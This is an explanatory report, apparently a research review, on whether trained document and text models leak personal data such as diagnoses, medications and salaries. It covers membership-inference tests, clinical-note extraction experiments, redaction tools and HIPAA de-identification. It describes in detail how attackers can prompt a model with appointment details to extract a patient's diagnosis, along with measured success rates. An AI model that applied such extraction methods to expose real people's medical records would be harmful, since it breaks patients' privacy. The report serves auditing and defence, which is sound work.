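The weights need to move less for a training document because the model has already been trained to give its correct answers. As with sharp and blurred scans, training changes the weights less when the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. A model trained on the Pellow letter might start with a probability of 0.95 for "epilepsy". On a similar letter outside the training set, it might start at 0.6, so the weights would have to move further. But a model may also give 0.95 on a new letter that is clearly printed, and the test could mistake that letter for a training document.

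With black-box access, the tester can't fine-tune the target model, so they train a substitute. They ask the target the questions about every document under test, train a publicly available model to give the same answers, and run the six steps on that model. Since the substitute trains on all the documents, any difference in results between documents must come from the target's answers. The target is probably right more often about its own training documents, so the substitute copies more mistakes on the other documents and has to change more to correct them.

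### How many training documents DocMIA finds

Nguyen and colleagues tested Donut, two sizes of Pix2Struct, and VT5, which takes both OCR text and the page image. They used pages from the DocVQA dataset and the invoices that Tito and colleagues had collected. Each test had 300 training documents and 300 others, so random guessing would be right half the time. The white-box version that adjusts one layer was right for 67% to 80% of documents.

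The table gives the share of training documents found when the test wrongly flags 3% of documents not used in training (9 out of 300), because accuracy alone doesn't show how often a positive result is wrong. Each figure is for the most successful version of DocMIA.

| Model and documents | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, DocVQA | 10.7% | 23.0% |
| Pix2Struct (smaller), DocVQA | 11.0% | 16.7% |
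| VT5, DocVQA | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Donut, invoices | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| VT5, invoices | 8.7% | 6.3% |

The black-box test found more documents than white-box DocMIA in three of the five cases, although *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2023) argues that access to a model's internals makes membership inference easier. Checking only whether the loss was low also found more than white-box DocMIA in two cases, with 14.0% for VT5 on DocVQA and 14.7% for Donut on invoices.

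These results are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose some of DocMIA's settings according to how well it performed on documents they already knew were in or out of the training data, which a real tester could not do. In the invoice dataset, about 40% of the invoices in the test split also came from companies with no invoices in the training data, so DocMIA may partly have detected whether the model was trained on a company's invoices rather than on the specific document.

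The tester also had the exact training questions. When Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to reword them, the one-layer version's accuracy fell from 80% to 68% for Donut on DocVQA, but by less than three percentage points in the other three cases they report. The test could also detect documents that had only one question. For VT5 on DocVQA, it identified 86% of the 51 such training documents, compared with 77% of all 300. Both rates are for the looser threshold, and there is no matching count of false alarms for one-question documents.

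### Allowing for easy pages

A newer test, LIBRA, addresses the problem of easy pages by estimating how a model would answer if it had never trained on the document. Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, fine-tune a public model on similar documents and generate 15 slightly different versions of it, based on how its weights varied during training. They convert the probability p of the correct answer into a score, S = ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculate:

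z = (target model's score − average score of the 15 versions) / standard deviation of those 15 scores

If the target gives "epilepsy" a probability of 0.95, its score is 2.94. Suppose the 15 versions average 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then z is 3.1, which suggests that the target was trained on the letter. If the letter is easy to read, the versions might average 2.8 instead, and z would be only about 0.4.

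LIBRA was tested on three general multimodal models after a single pass through the fine-tuning data. Real invoices of similar appearance were split at random into training documents and others, to prevent the test from detecting irrelevant differences. At a 3% false-positive rate, LIBRA found 38% of the training invoices for both Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL, and 14% for DeepSeek-VL2. With only the page image and reworded questions, it found 33% for Idefics2, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for DeepSeek-VL2. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on a small set leaves a detectable trace even in models of 7 or 8 billion weights.

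The tester needs the public base model, similar documents, and the probabilities that the target model assigns to answers. With these, the computation for Qwen2-VL takes only about eight and a half hours on one graphics processor.

On questions about X-rays and other medical scans, LIBRA did little better than chance, finding about 6% of the training examples at the same false-positive rate. However, the experiment tested whether a particular question and answer had been used in training, and the same scan could appear with different questions among both the training and the non-training examples. The result therefore does not show that a patient's scan would be hard to detect. The experiment also did not include medical letters.

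### Testing for a company instead of a document

In 2023, Tito and colleagues tested whether any invoice from a given company had been in VT5's training data. The tester had other invoices from the company, but not the ones used in training. The simplest version measured how accurately the model answered questions about these other invoices, then used that accuracy to cluster the companies into two groups. Another version assumed the tester already knew the answer for 15% of the companies. It also used the model's loss and confidence, and how much each had changed during fine-tuning.

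The simplest version of the test was right for 56% of companies, barely better than the roughly 53% from answering "not used" every time. It reached 65% for companies with at least ten questions, and the best combination of methods reached 67%. A competitor could use such a test to look for a rival's suppliers, but the results would contain many errors.

The same approach could let a patient with a recent hospital letter test a model for traces of earlier letters about her, without having copies of them. No one has tested this with patients, and a person's letters may have less in common than a company's invoices, which share a logo and layout.

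### The objection from large pre-trained models

Some impressive results for membership inference came from flawed comparisons. In one benchmark for multimodal models, the training images were older photographs, and the non-training images were taken after the model was trained. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) separated the two groups using only image features, without querying the model under test. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.949, meaning it ranked a random training image above a random non-training image 94.9% of the time. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that methods using no information from the model beat the best known tests on most multimodal benchmarks.

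Miyamoto and colleagues then built a benchmark of 6,000 images with closely matched groups and a model whose training data was fully public. On this benchmark, ten existing tests had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. The team suggests that training on billions of images reduces the influence of each one. But the images were general web pictures, and none of the tests compared the target model with models trained without the image, as LIBRA does.

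Stronger tests work somewhat better on text models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained such comparison models for language models of up to 1 billion weights. Membership inference could succeed, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* tested a model trained on patients' health records and found no statistically significant difference between 10,000 samples from training and test patients.

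In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2, a public text model with 1 billion weights, and inserted one randomly chosen text from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then compared the result with the released model, whose training data was otherwise identical. Among texts that were new to the model and inserted once, the inserted text became more probable relative to its partner in 85% of pairs. Yet at a 1% false-positive rate, the basic test identified only 3.8% of the inserted texts, and a refined version identified 8.8%. Insertion had an effect on average, but the effect varied too much to show whether most individual texts had been used in training.

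Repetition made detection much easier. The basic test detected about 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the last two figures rest on only about 100 pairs each. This helps explain why fine-tuned document models, which often train on the same page many times, are easier to test than pre-trained ones.

A model also improves on documents that resemble its training data. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers left out of training still became more probable under the model, and this rise was larger than the additional rise from including a paper. A model trained on a hospital's discharge letters would probably predict Pellow's letter well even if the hospital had left hers out. A fair test has to compare her letter with others from the same hospital that were not in the training data.

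### Using the test as an audit

A patient or employee who suspects that a developer took a record could use membership inference to look for evidence. They often have a legitimate copy of the document, which an attacker may lack. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that regulators could use the method to support suspicions of unlawful training. Nguyen and colleagues propose that law firms use DocMIA to check for confidential contracts and court filings.

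How strongly a positive result suggests that a document was used in training depends on how likely that was before the test. Suppose Owen Tarrant tests his employment contract with a method that detects 38% of training documents and wrongly flags 3% of others. A positive result raises the chance that the contract was in the training data to 93% if it was 50% before the test, but only to 11% if it was 1%. A negative result lowers a 50% chance only to 39%, because the method misses 62% of training documents.

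Tarrant would also struggle to know the test's true false-positive rate. When Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues set LIBRA's threshold separately for each document, aiming for a rate of 3% on Qwen2-VL, the actual rate was 12.7%. To measure the rate himself, Tarrant would need similar contracts that he knew were not in the training data. Contracts written after training ended would qualify, but they might differ in wording or layout, which was the flaw in the older image benchmark.

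Evidence from many documents is much stronger. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That required an almost ideal comparison model, and it took 87 pairs with the public version of OLMo from before the extra training. The pairs also had to be properly matched. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that had not been inserted into the training data with posts from a question-and-answer website, the test gave a false alarm more than 99.9% of the time.

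A union that pooled its members' contracts could therefore make a stronger case than Tarrant could alone, provided it also had comparable contracts from outside the training set. A regulator with access to the developer's training files could search them for the contracts, so a statistical test is most useful when the developer has deleted the files or refuses to show them.

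## What has been measured for diagnoses, medications and salaries

The best evidence that a trained model can reveal someone's diagnosis comes from text models trained on clinical notes. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on scanned medical letters, and there is even less evidence on salaries. The measured rates for diagnoses and medications therefore come from typed text and cannot be assumed to hold for document images.

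### What an attacker needs to know about a patient

Ronaghi and colleagues continued pre-training Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes still contained names and other identifiers. The researchers then gave the model some facts about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note disclosed any of six conditions or events: anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, HIV or an abortion.

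They repeated this for six levels of knowledge, starting with facts that a casual acquaintance might know. The table gives the AUROC, an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the attacker knows | Average of all six | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same facts and the name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
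| The same facts, the name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| The appointment details and the reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| The appointment details, the reason and the history of the illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Demographic facts alone gave results close to chance. The large jump came with appointment details, which a relative could read in a reminder email.

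A model might also guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex. To measure this, Ronaghi and colleagues selected 400 patients for each condition. Half had notes in the training data and half did not, and each half contained 100 patients with the condition and 100 without it. The researchers matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes.

Given only demographic facts, the model did equally well on patients whose notes it had trained on and on other patients. Given appointment details, its AUROC was higher for patients in the training data by 0.22 on average, by 0.29 for abortion and by 0.32 for HIV. For HIV, its AUROC on the other patients was about 0.50, which is chance, so its success depended on having trained on the patients' notes. The patients with HIV in the two groups were imperfectly matched and differed noticeably in sex. But within the training data, patients with and without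 HIV were well matched, so sex alone can't explain how the model told them apart.

GPT-5 classified each generated note by whether it disclosed the condition. It often wrongly counted a symptom as a disclosure, so the researchers rechecked all 1,084 positive classifications based only on symptoms and reversed 890 of them.

### What an AUROC of 0.91 means for a patient

AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a random patient with the condition ranks above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Because each generated note in this experiment either attributed the condition to the patient or denied it, the AUROC is the average of the model's accuracy on patients with the condition and its accuracy on patients without it. The published figures for abortion imply that the model was right about 58 of 64 patients who had had an abortion and 11 of 12 who had not. These rates, 90.6%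 and 91.7%, average to an AUROC of 91.1%.

Those 76 patients are only part of the 200, because Ronaghi and colleagues left out notes that didn't settle the question either way. About 101 of the 200 had an abortion on record, and the model disclosed it for 58 of them, or 57%. The same calculation for HIV gives 31 of 91, or 34%. These rates describe a patient's risk better than the AUROC does.

An attacker also needs to know how often a disclosure is true. In the test, 98% of the abortion disclosures were correct, but about half of the test patients had had an abortion, compared with 7.8% of patients in the whole training set. At that lower share, 78 of 1,000 patients would have an abortion on record, and at a rate of 57%, the model would correctly disclose about 45 of these abortions. The model made one false disclosure about the 99 test patients without an abortion, or roughly 1%, so it would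 make about 9 among the other 922 patients. Of the 54 disclosures, 45 would therefore be correct, or 83%.

HIV is rarer, affecting about 1% of the training patients. The model made no false HIV disclosures about 109 patients, but this could easily happen even if the true error rate were 1%. At that rate, the model would make about ten false disclosures and only three correct ones per 1,000 patients.

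### Why the rates may be lower elsewhere

Ronaghi and colleagues wanted an upper bound on the harm, so they trained only on patients with at least one of the six conditions. They also tested the model after its third pass through the notes, although its loss on other patients' notes was lowest after the first pass and then rose. A developer who stopped training after the first pass might get a model that memorises less.

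The format of the prompts probably helped too. Notes in this collection begin with the appointment details, so a prompt with those details reproduced the opening of a real training note. The prompts with demographic facts were descriptions in a different format, so some of the increase between the two types of prompt may come from the layout. An attacker would need to know the layout as well as the facts, but anyone who had read one note from the same software would know it.

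When the model was given appointment details, 95.9% of the notes it generated repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own records, drawing on an average of 2.8 different notes. But template wording made up 36% of the matching text, and about 87.5% in the section that lists symptoms by body system. Because 45% of the matching passages also appeared in other patients' notes, a simple count of copied text overstates the harm.

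Copying within one patient's record has the opposite effect. Clinicians often paste text from an old note into a new one, and 37.5% of the revealing passages that were unique to a patient occurred in several of that patient's notes. This repetition probably made them easier to memorise.

### Personal details from hospital records

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned text models to suggest diagnoses, using records of 10,000 inpatients from the Yale New Haven Health System. Fine-tuning improved accuracy, which gives hospitals a good reason to do it. The first diagnosis suggested by an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was right for 48.6% of test patients before fine-tuning and 54.8% afterwards.

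The researchers then gave the models the opening tokens of training records and had them continue the text. Given the first 50 tokens, the fine-tuned Llama 3 reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original for 2.3% of records, and given the first 500, it did so for 28.2%. Before fine-tuning, the rates were zero and 7.2%, so most of this copying came from training on the records.

In a medical version of Llama 3, stopping training when diagnostic accuracy peaked did not prevent memorisation. Accuracy kept improving until the seventh pass through the training data, but memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth.

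The fine-tuned Llama 3's outputs for the 10,000 records contained 3,192 pieces of PHI that the researchers confirmed in the source records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The total is hard to interpret because Li, Qian and colleagues don't give the same count for the model before fine-tuning, which could also have guessed some ages and dates. Some of the names may not belong to patients, since the published example, with invented details, is the name of a doctor who signed a report.

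In a separate check, the researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 128 sensitive details. The paper also reports a count of 98, which excludes 30 pieces of protected health information that the detection software had missed. Most of those 30 gave only the patient's sex.

The 98 other details vary greatly in seriousness. They include 19 histories of drug, alcohol or tobacco use and 32 statements that a relative had supplied the medical history. Only seven are medications. These seven are the closest published evidence for a detail like Joan Pellow's lamotrigine, and they came from prompts that contained part of the patient's record.

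Later training does not necessarily remove what a model has memorised. Li, Qian and colleagues compared Meditron-7B, a medical text model, before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. Both versions reproduced 62% to 87% of the clinical guideline passages that at least one of them reproduced, depending on the length of the prompt. Guidelines are not patient records, but a hospital should not rely on further training to remove memorised data.

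### Details in the input but not in the answer

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* tests whether a model memorises personal details, such as names and addresses, that appear in its training data but that it isn't trained to output. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich fine-tuned text models on a collection of 26,306 German discharge letters. They trained the models to write each patient's follow-up plan from the rest of the letter, and masked personal details in the target plans. They then gave the models the 50 tokens before a personal detail and checked whether the models produced the detail next.

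| Correct details from Llama 3.2 1B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 | 1 |
| Dates | 1,339 | 1,342 |
| Postcodes | 775 | 30 |

The first column shows that the model could guess almost as many dates without having trained on the letters, so the 1,342 dates alone are not evidence of a serious leak. Supplying the first letter of each name raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91, but they included only 15 different names in both cases.

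A looser test counted any name that occurred somewhere in the dataset, whether or not it belonged in that letter. On this test, a version with 3 billion weights matched 558 different names before fine-tuning and 1,236 afterwards. The model may have memorised some of these, but learning which names are common in Munich letters would also increase the count.

The researchers also told the fine-tuned 1-billion-weight model to "recover" text it had previously encountered, and it produced 17,725 different names from the dataset. Before fine-tuning, the model produced 17,282 names with the same prompt. The researchers concluded that the plainer test underestimates memorisation, but it seems more likely that the prompt made both versions list common names.

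How often a name appeared was also a poor predictor of whether the model produced it. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger.

These results are fairly reassuring for names in a letterhead, but less so for diagnoses and drugs, which the study did not measure. A follow-up plan for Pellow might read "continue lamotrigine, review by the epilepsy clinic in six weeks". Masking her name would leave the drug and the epilepsy clinic in the target answer, because the model needs to learn to write them.

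### From clinical notes to scanned letters

The case for applying these results to document images rests on four premises:

1. Document models learn to produce text in much the same way as text models.
2. Developers who train them on medical letters include the diagnoses in the text to be produced.
3. Document models retain details about individual people.
4. An attacker can prompt a document model with facts like those that worked on the text model.

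If all four are true, a document model trained on Pellow's discharge letter could reveal her epilepsy to someone who knows when and where she had her appointment.

Document models have a similar training objective to text models, but they can read a word from the page instead of memorising it. A text model learning to predict "epilepsy" in a typed note sees only the text before that word, while a document model's input is the whole page, including the word. The comparison with text models is therefore closest for faxes and other poor scans, where the word is harder to read.

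The diagnosis is part of the target text if a model learns to transcribe whole letters or to answer "What is the diagnosis?", but not if a hospital trains it only to extract names and appointment dates for filing. The Munich results suggest that models retain much less of the text outside the answers. So do the results from Ju and colleagues, who added ID numbers to unrelated training images.

There is good evidence that document models retain personal details, but it covers only names, email addresses and document numbers. A diagnosis might be easier for a model to retain because it can be a single familiar word, but it might also be easier to attach to the wrong patient. Ronaghi and colleagues showed that a text model can retain the link between patient and diagnosis for at least some people.

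Their patients had an average of 14 notes each, and the model trained on each note three times, for an average of 42 exposures per patient. A hospital could easily exceed that by fine-tuning a document model on several letters per patient, with a few questions about each. A general model trained on a web crawl that picked up one copy of Pellow's letter would have far fewer chances to learn it.

The attacker's prompt is the least tested part of the argument. Someone who knew Pellow's name, date of birth, clinic and appointment date could type a mock letter with the diagnosis left blank. It would resemble the real letter less closely than the slightly rotated pages Pinto and colleagues tried, but more closely than the unrelated pages, so their results don't show whether it would work.

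The argument gives a hospital good reason to test a document model for leaked diagnoses before letting outsiders use it. The result of the test can't be predicted from the argument, and the 57% figure for abortion is not an estimate for scanned letters. The argument is much weaker for a general model that trained on a letter once, among millions of other pages.

### Salaries

There seems to be no published test of whether a model trained on employment contracts or payslips reveals anyone's pay. The closest is MM-Privacy, the dataset Chen and colleagues used when they asked models for other people's details from memory. In one of its four scenarios, a hiring manager wants help with a job application form.

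The models learned descriptions that gave each invented person's name, sex, date of birth, address, email address, phone number and social security number, but no salary. The researchers asked the models only for the email address, phone number and social security number, and did not report separate results for hiring. Their work shows that models can retain details from employment paperwork, but not whether they would retain salaries.

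Chen and colleagues found no simple relationship between the size of the training set and how often attacks succeeded. For the model xGen, attacks succeeded more often when the training set grew from 200 to 500 images, then less often when it grew to 1,000. Halden Freight's 60 contracts would be below that range.

An employer could not rely on instructing the model not to act on private information in images. With that instruction, LLaVA-1.6 refused almost every request, but Idefics2 revealed memorized social security numbers in 36% of direct requests, compared with 15% without it.

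More is known about how well models guess income. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, gave six multimodal models the posts and pictures of more than 500 invented social media users and asked them to guess twelve personal attributes of each user. Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100.

| Attribute | Range of average scores across the six models |
|---|---|
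| Occupation | 67 to 78 |
| Health status | 34 to 51 |
| Income | 0.1 to 5.4 |

Human volunteers did no better on a smaller set of profiles, scoring 50 for health and zero for income. The models had never trained on these profiles, so the scores measure guessing, not memorisation. They still help in planning a memorisation test because they suggest how often a model would guess correctly. The dataset's creators had based each person's income on their occupation, yet models that usually got the occupation right failed on income.

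A correct salary would therefore be stronger evidence of memorisation than a correct diagnosis. Suppose payroll managers earn between £40,000 and £60,000, in steps of £250. That gives 81 possible salaries, so a random guess would match Owen Tarrant's £48,250 about 1.2% of the time. A guess could be right much more often if the employer used a published pay scale, so a test would need contracts from employers that don't use one. It would also need to count near misses, because "about £48,000" would tell Tarrant's colleagues most of what they wanted to know.

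*Evaluating Semantic and Syntactic Understanding in Large Language Models for Payroll Systems* (2026) tests whether five commercial models can calculate net pay from figures the user supplies, such as hours, hourly rates and taxes. This and other existing payroll benchmarks do not measure whether models reveal salaries from their training data.

For a direct test, researchers could generate contracts for invented employees with random salaries, then run the same hidden-answer comparison that Pinto and colleagues used for business documents. The same design would work for discharge letters if they assigned the diagnoses at random and removed clues such as drug names.

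## Removing personal data from documents before training

Developers who clean documents before training usually remove identifiers, such as names, and keep the rest, because a model that has to read diagnoses needs examples of them in its training data. If the cleaning works, a model trained on a discharge letter can learn that a patient has epilepsy and takes lamotrigine, but it cannot learn from the letter who the patient is.

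### How software cleans a page

OCR software first converts the scan into words with coordinates. A detector then flags the words that are personal data, usually by two methods. Pattern matching finds details with a regular format, such as email addresses and dates. A named-entity model uses context to find the names of people, places and organisations. Presidio, the Microsoft tool used in the CommonPool audit, combines both. The software then uses the coordinates of the flagged words to cover them in the scan.

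Developers can cover detected personal data with a black box or replace it with a substitute, such as "Mary Dunn" in place of "Joan Pellow". Black boxes are simpler, but a reader can infer that any name still visible is real. A real name that the detector missed is harder to spot among invented ones.

The software has to make the same change in every copy of the text, including the training answers. A PDF may have a text layer as well as a picture, and a black box drawn over "Joan Pellow" in the picture leaves her name in the text layer, where a training pipeline would extract it. If a developer writes questions and answers from the original letter and then covers the name only in the picture, the model is trained to answer "Joan Pellow" about a page that doesn't show her name. Because the model can't read the name there, training rewards it only for memorising it.

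### Small miss rates in large collections

If every page has eight identifiers and a detector catches 99% of them, it will catch all eight on about 92.3% of pages (0.99 to the power of 8). The other 7.7% keep at least one identifier, which is about 77,000 pages in a collection of a million. To get that number below 1,000, the detector could miss only one identifier in 8,000.

This calculation treats each miss as independent, but the software may miss all eight identifiers on a faint fax. The same number of misses would then affect fewer pages, but each of those pages would show the patient's name together with her date of birth and hospital number.

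In *LeakageBench*, Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026) marked up 500 pages of American business documents and found an average of 8.63 critical identifiers per page. These were names, contact details, and numbers, such as customer IDs, that can be used to look up a person.

OCR alone gets far more than 1% of identifiers wrong. Amazon's Textract misread or missed 14.6% of the critical identifiers, and the free program Tesseract misread or missed 17.9%. A detector might still flag a slightly misspelt name, but 8.4% of the identifiers had no close match in Textract's output. At that rate, about half of all pages with eight identifiers would keep at least one, even with a perfect detector. The identifiers left behind may also pose the greatest risk, because Donut memorised far more answers when its training pages were hard to read.

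CommonPool's face blurring missed many faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images from the dataset. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed real human faces in 854 of them. That is under 1% of the sample, but at the same rate, the full dataset of 12.8 billion images would include about 109 million with missed faces, with a published range of 100 to 119 million.

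Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), so many would be difficult to recognise. Others were clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name. The estimate is a minimum because the second detector also misses faces. CommonPool's creators published the coordinates of every face they detected so that the faces could be blurred, but anyone who turns the blurring off can use those coordinates to extract the faces.

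### Weak points on a discharge letter

*LeakageBench* contains no medical pages and few handwritten ones, so its rates may not hold for the Pellow letter. The OCR program may turn a nurse's note in the margin, "Joan's sister will collect her", into nonsense, leaving the detector no name to find. A crooked "Received" stamp puts a date at an angle across the text. An upright redaction rectangle fits the date badly, so it may leave part of it visible or hide the dose under the stamp.

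A small header may repeat a patient's name and hospital number on every page, and missing a single copy leaves the patient identifiable. Some detectors have no category for hospital numbers. In tests by Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, Presidio and Amazon's Comprehend covered names and contact details but none of the numbers that can be looked up to identify someone.

Barcodes in medical records are often unique to a patient or event, according to HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, but they contain no characters for OCR to read. The guidance also notes that it can be hard to tell whether "5/97" is a date or a ratio.

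An image file's metadata may contain personal data. If Pellow photographed the letter at home, her phone may have stored the coordinates of her house in the file. Hong and colleagues checked about 5,000 CommonPool images with location tags and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of those also had a full name in the metadata. Models that train on pixels and text don't normally receive metadata, so it mainly exposes her to people who have the dataset.

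Even if the software removed all of this, anyone who knew about Pellow's appointment could still connect the diagnosis to her through the clinic's name and the visit date.

### Multimodal models as detectors

A multimodal model can look for personal details directly in an image, without a separate OCR step. In *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise private text in images and return its coordinates for masking. They report a significant improvement over existing methods.

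General models did less well on business documents. In *LeakageBench*, GPT-5.5 placed its boxes much more accurately when it could crop and zoom in on the page. Even then, it left at least one critical identifier unprotected on 96.8% of pages. Comprehend had the same rate, and none of the 14 configurations tested did better. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, gave unusable output for 33% and 46% of pages, respectively.

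The 96.8% figure overstates how many pages would show a legible identifier. An identifier counted as protected only if its predicted box had the right label and an overlap score of at least 0.75. The score is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If a name measures 100 by 20 pixels, a predicted box with a four-pixel margin on every side hides it completely but scores only 0.66 (2,000/3,024), so the name counts as a leak.

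With the threshold at 0.5, GPT-5.5's failure rate fell to 77.5%. Only about 23 of the 4,315 critical identifiers had no box touching them. Enlarging every box might therefore prevent many of the leaks, but it would also hide some neighbouring text. The benchmark does not measure how many identifiers would still be legible.

A hospital that sends letters to a commercial model for redaction discloses the unredacted originals to the company that runs the model. Using a model on the hospital's own computers avoids this.

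### HIPAA's two standards

HIPAA gives American hospitals two ways to establish that a record is de-identified. Once it is, the privacy rule no longer restricts its use, including for training. The first standard, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

1. names
2. places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
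3. dates, except the year, and exact ages over 89
4. telephone numbers
5. fax numbers
6. email addresses
7. social security numbers
8. medical record numbers
9. health plan numbers
10. account numbers
11. certificate and licence numbers
12. vehicle identifiers, including number plates
13. device identifiers and serial numbers
14. web addresses
15. IP addresses
16. biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints
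17. full-face photographs and comparable images
18. any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient. HHS interprets this narrowly, so a hospital can know about research on re-identifying patients and still meet the standard. It would fail if it knowingly left in a description of the patient as the "former president of the State University".

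Applied to the Pellow letter, Safe Harbor would remove her name, the barcode, and the day and month of her birth and visit, but leave "epilepsy", "lamotrigine" and 1957. It does not expressly require the hospital to remove her neurologist's name, which could lead a reader to the clinic.

The second standard, expert determination, requires someone with suitable statistical expertise to conclude, and document, that there is a "very small" risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. There is no fixed list of identifiers to remove, and HHS sets no numerical limit for that risk. Some experts put an expiry date on their conclusions because technology and the available data change.

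This standard can allow more useful data, such as exact visit dates, but the expert's conclusion depends on who will receive the data. An expert might accept visit dates in letters that go to one research team under contract. If the team then releases a model trained on the letters, the expert would also need to consider the model's users, who could include the clinic's receptionist. HHS acknowledges that the remaining risk under either standard is "not zero".

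### What "Masking Is Not Enough" measured

In *Masking Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Shrestha, Xie and colleagues compared two ways to redact identifiers in medical images. One covers them with black boxes, and the other, which is less visible, uses a generative model to fill in the area. The researchers took 8,231 test examples from three medical image question-answering datasets and added invented names, birth dates, record numbers and hospital identifiers to both the images and the questions. After redacting the images, they tested whether two OCR programs could recover the identifiers and had four medical models answer the questions.

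| Treatment of the image | Identifier tokens recovered by EasyOCR | Identifier tokens recovered by RapidOCR | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 40.9% | 6.72% |
| Black box | 0.054% | 0.029% | 6.67% |
| Generated fill, standard design | 0.0003% | 0.011% | 8.19% |
| Generated fill, the study's own design | 0.0016% | 0.015% | 8.22% |

Black boxes removed more than 99.8% of what OCR could recover, so the title refers mainly to the loss of useful image content. The evidence for that loss is weak. Black boxes lowered the share of exact answers by only 0.05 percentage points, and the gain from generated fills came from one model, since the other three gave no exact answers. When a Llama model judged whether answers were medically correct, the untreated images scored highest, at 60.5%, against 59.2% to 59.4% for the others. Restoring the background also matters less on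 a letter, where a name usually covers blank paper, than on an X-ray.

The near-perfect removal rates depend on knowing which identifiers to look for. Shrestha and colleagues found the text to cover by comparing the OCR output with a list of the identifiers they had added. A hospital could do something similar with its own files, because it knows which patient a letter is about and can search for that patient's name and number. Many developers, such as those with millions of scraped pages, have no list of the identifiers in their documents.

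The study used OCR both to find identifiers and to check that they had been removed, so an identifier that OCR can't read could stay on the image without counting as a leak. Before any redaction, the two OCR programs recovered only about 40% of the identifiers, so many leaks could have gone uncounted.

### Removing one person's data can expose another's

If a hospital finds that its model reveals Pellow's details, deletes her letter and retrains, the new model may reveal another patient's details that the old one did not. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with text models and email addresses in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on text containing addresses that each occurred once, then used 25,000 prompts to see which ones it revealed. After they removed the revealed addresses and retrained the model, the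 same prompts revealed others. It took four rounds before no more appeared.

Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. The models trained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses than five models retrained without any removal, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses were already close to extractable in the original model, which had assigned them higher probabilities than the addresses that never appeared.

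*The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), a study of image classifiers, found that removing the most vulnerable training examples improved privacy by a factor of two, less than the factor of 15 expected from simple arithmetic.

Removing more personal data generally seems safer. When Borkar and colleagues trained a model on all the addresses in their dataset, it revealed 283 of them, compared with 57 for a model trained on half. Adding addresses also tended to make those already in the training set up to about 7.5 times easier to extract. These results favour cleaning the whole collection rather than deleting only the records that a test has exposed. They also favour testing again after each retraining. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with document images.

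*The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) links traces of de-identification to greater memorisation in a model that generates chest X-rays. A distinctive pattern of black redaction boxes might similarly help a document model recognise a particular page, though this is untested.

### Synthetic documents

A developer can avoid using real records by filling letter templates with random names, dates and diagnoses. DocXPand-25k and IDNet take a similar approach to identity documents. A model trained on these letters could memorise an invented patient without harming anyone. But templates may lack the handwriting, stamps and poor-quality faxes that a hospital needs its model to read.

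Training a generator on real letters could make its synthetic letters more realistic, but the generator may memorise patients' details and reproduce them. A model trained on those synthetic letters could then memorise the same details.

The clearest measurements come from tables of personal data. *SoK* (2026) tested attacks that reconstruct hidden details about a person, and compared their success on people in a synthetic data generator's training data with their success on similar people outside it. For TabDDPM, a diffusion model, which generates records by gradually removing noise, success was 13.5 percentage points higher on the training group. The difference was between −0.1 and 2.3 points for four other generators, and 13 to 20 points for two methods that edit real records by deleting some values or swapping them between people. Synthetic data can therefore protect people better than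 edited records, but this depends heavily on the generator.

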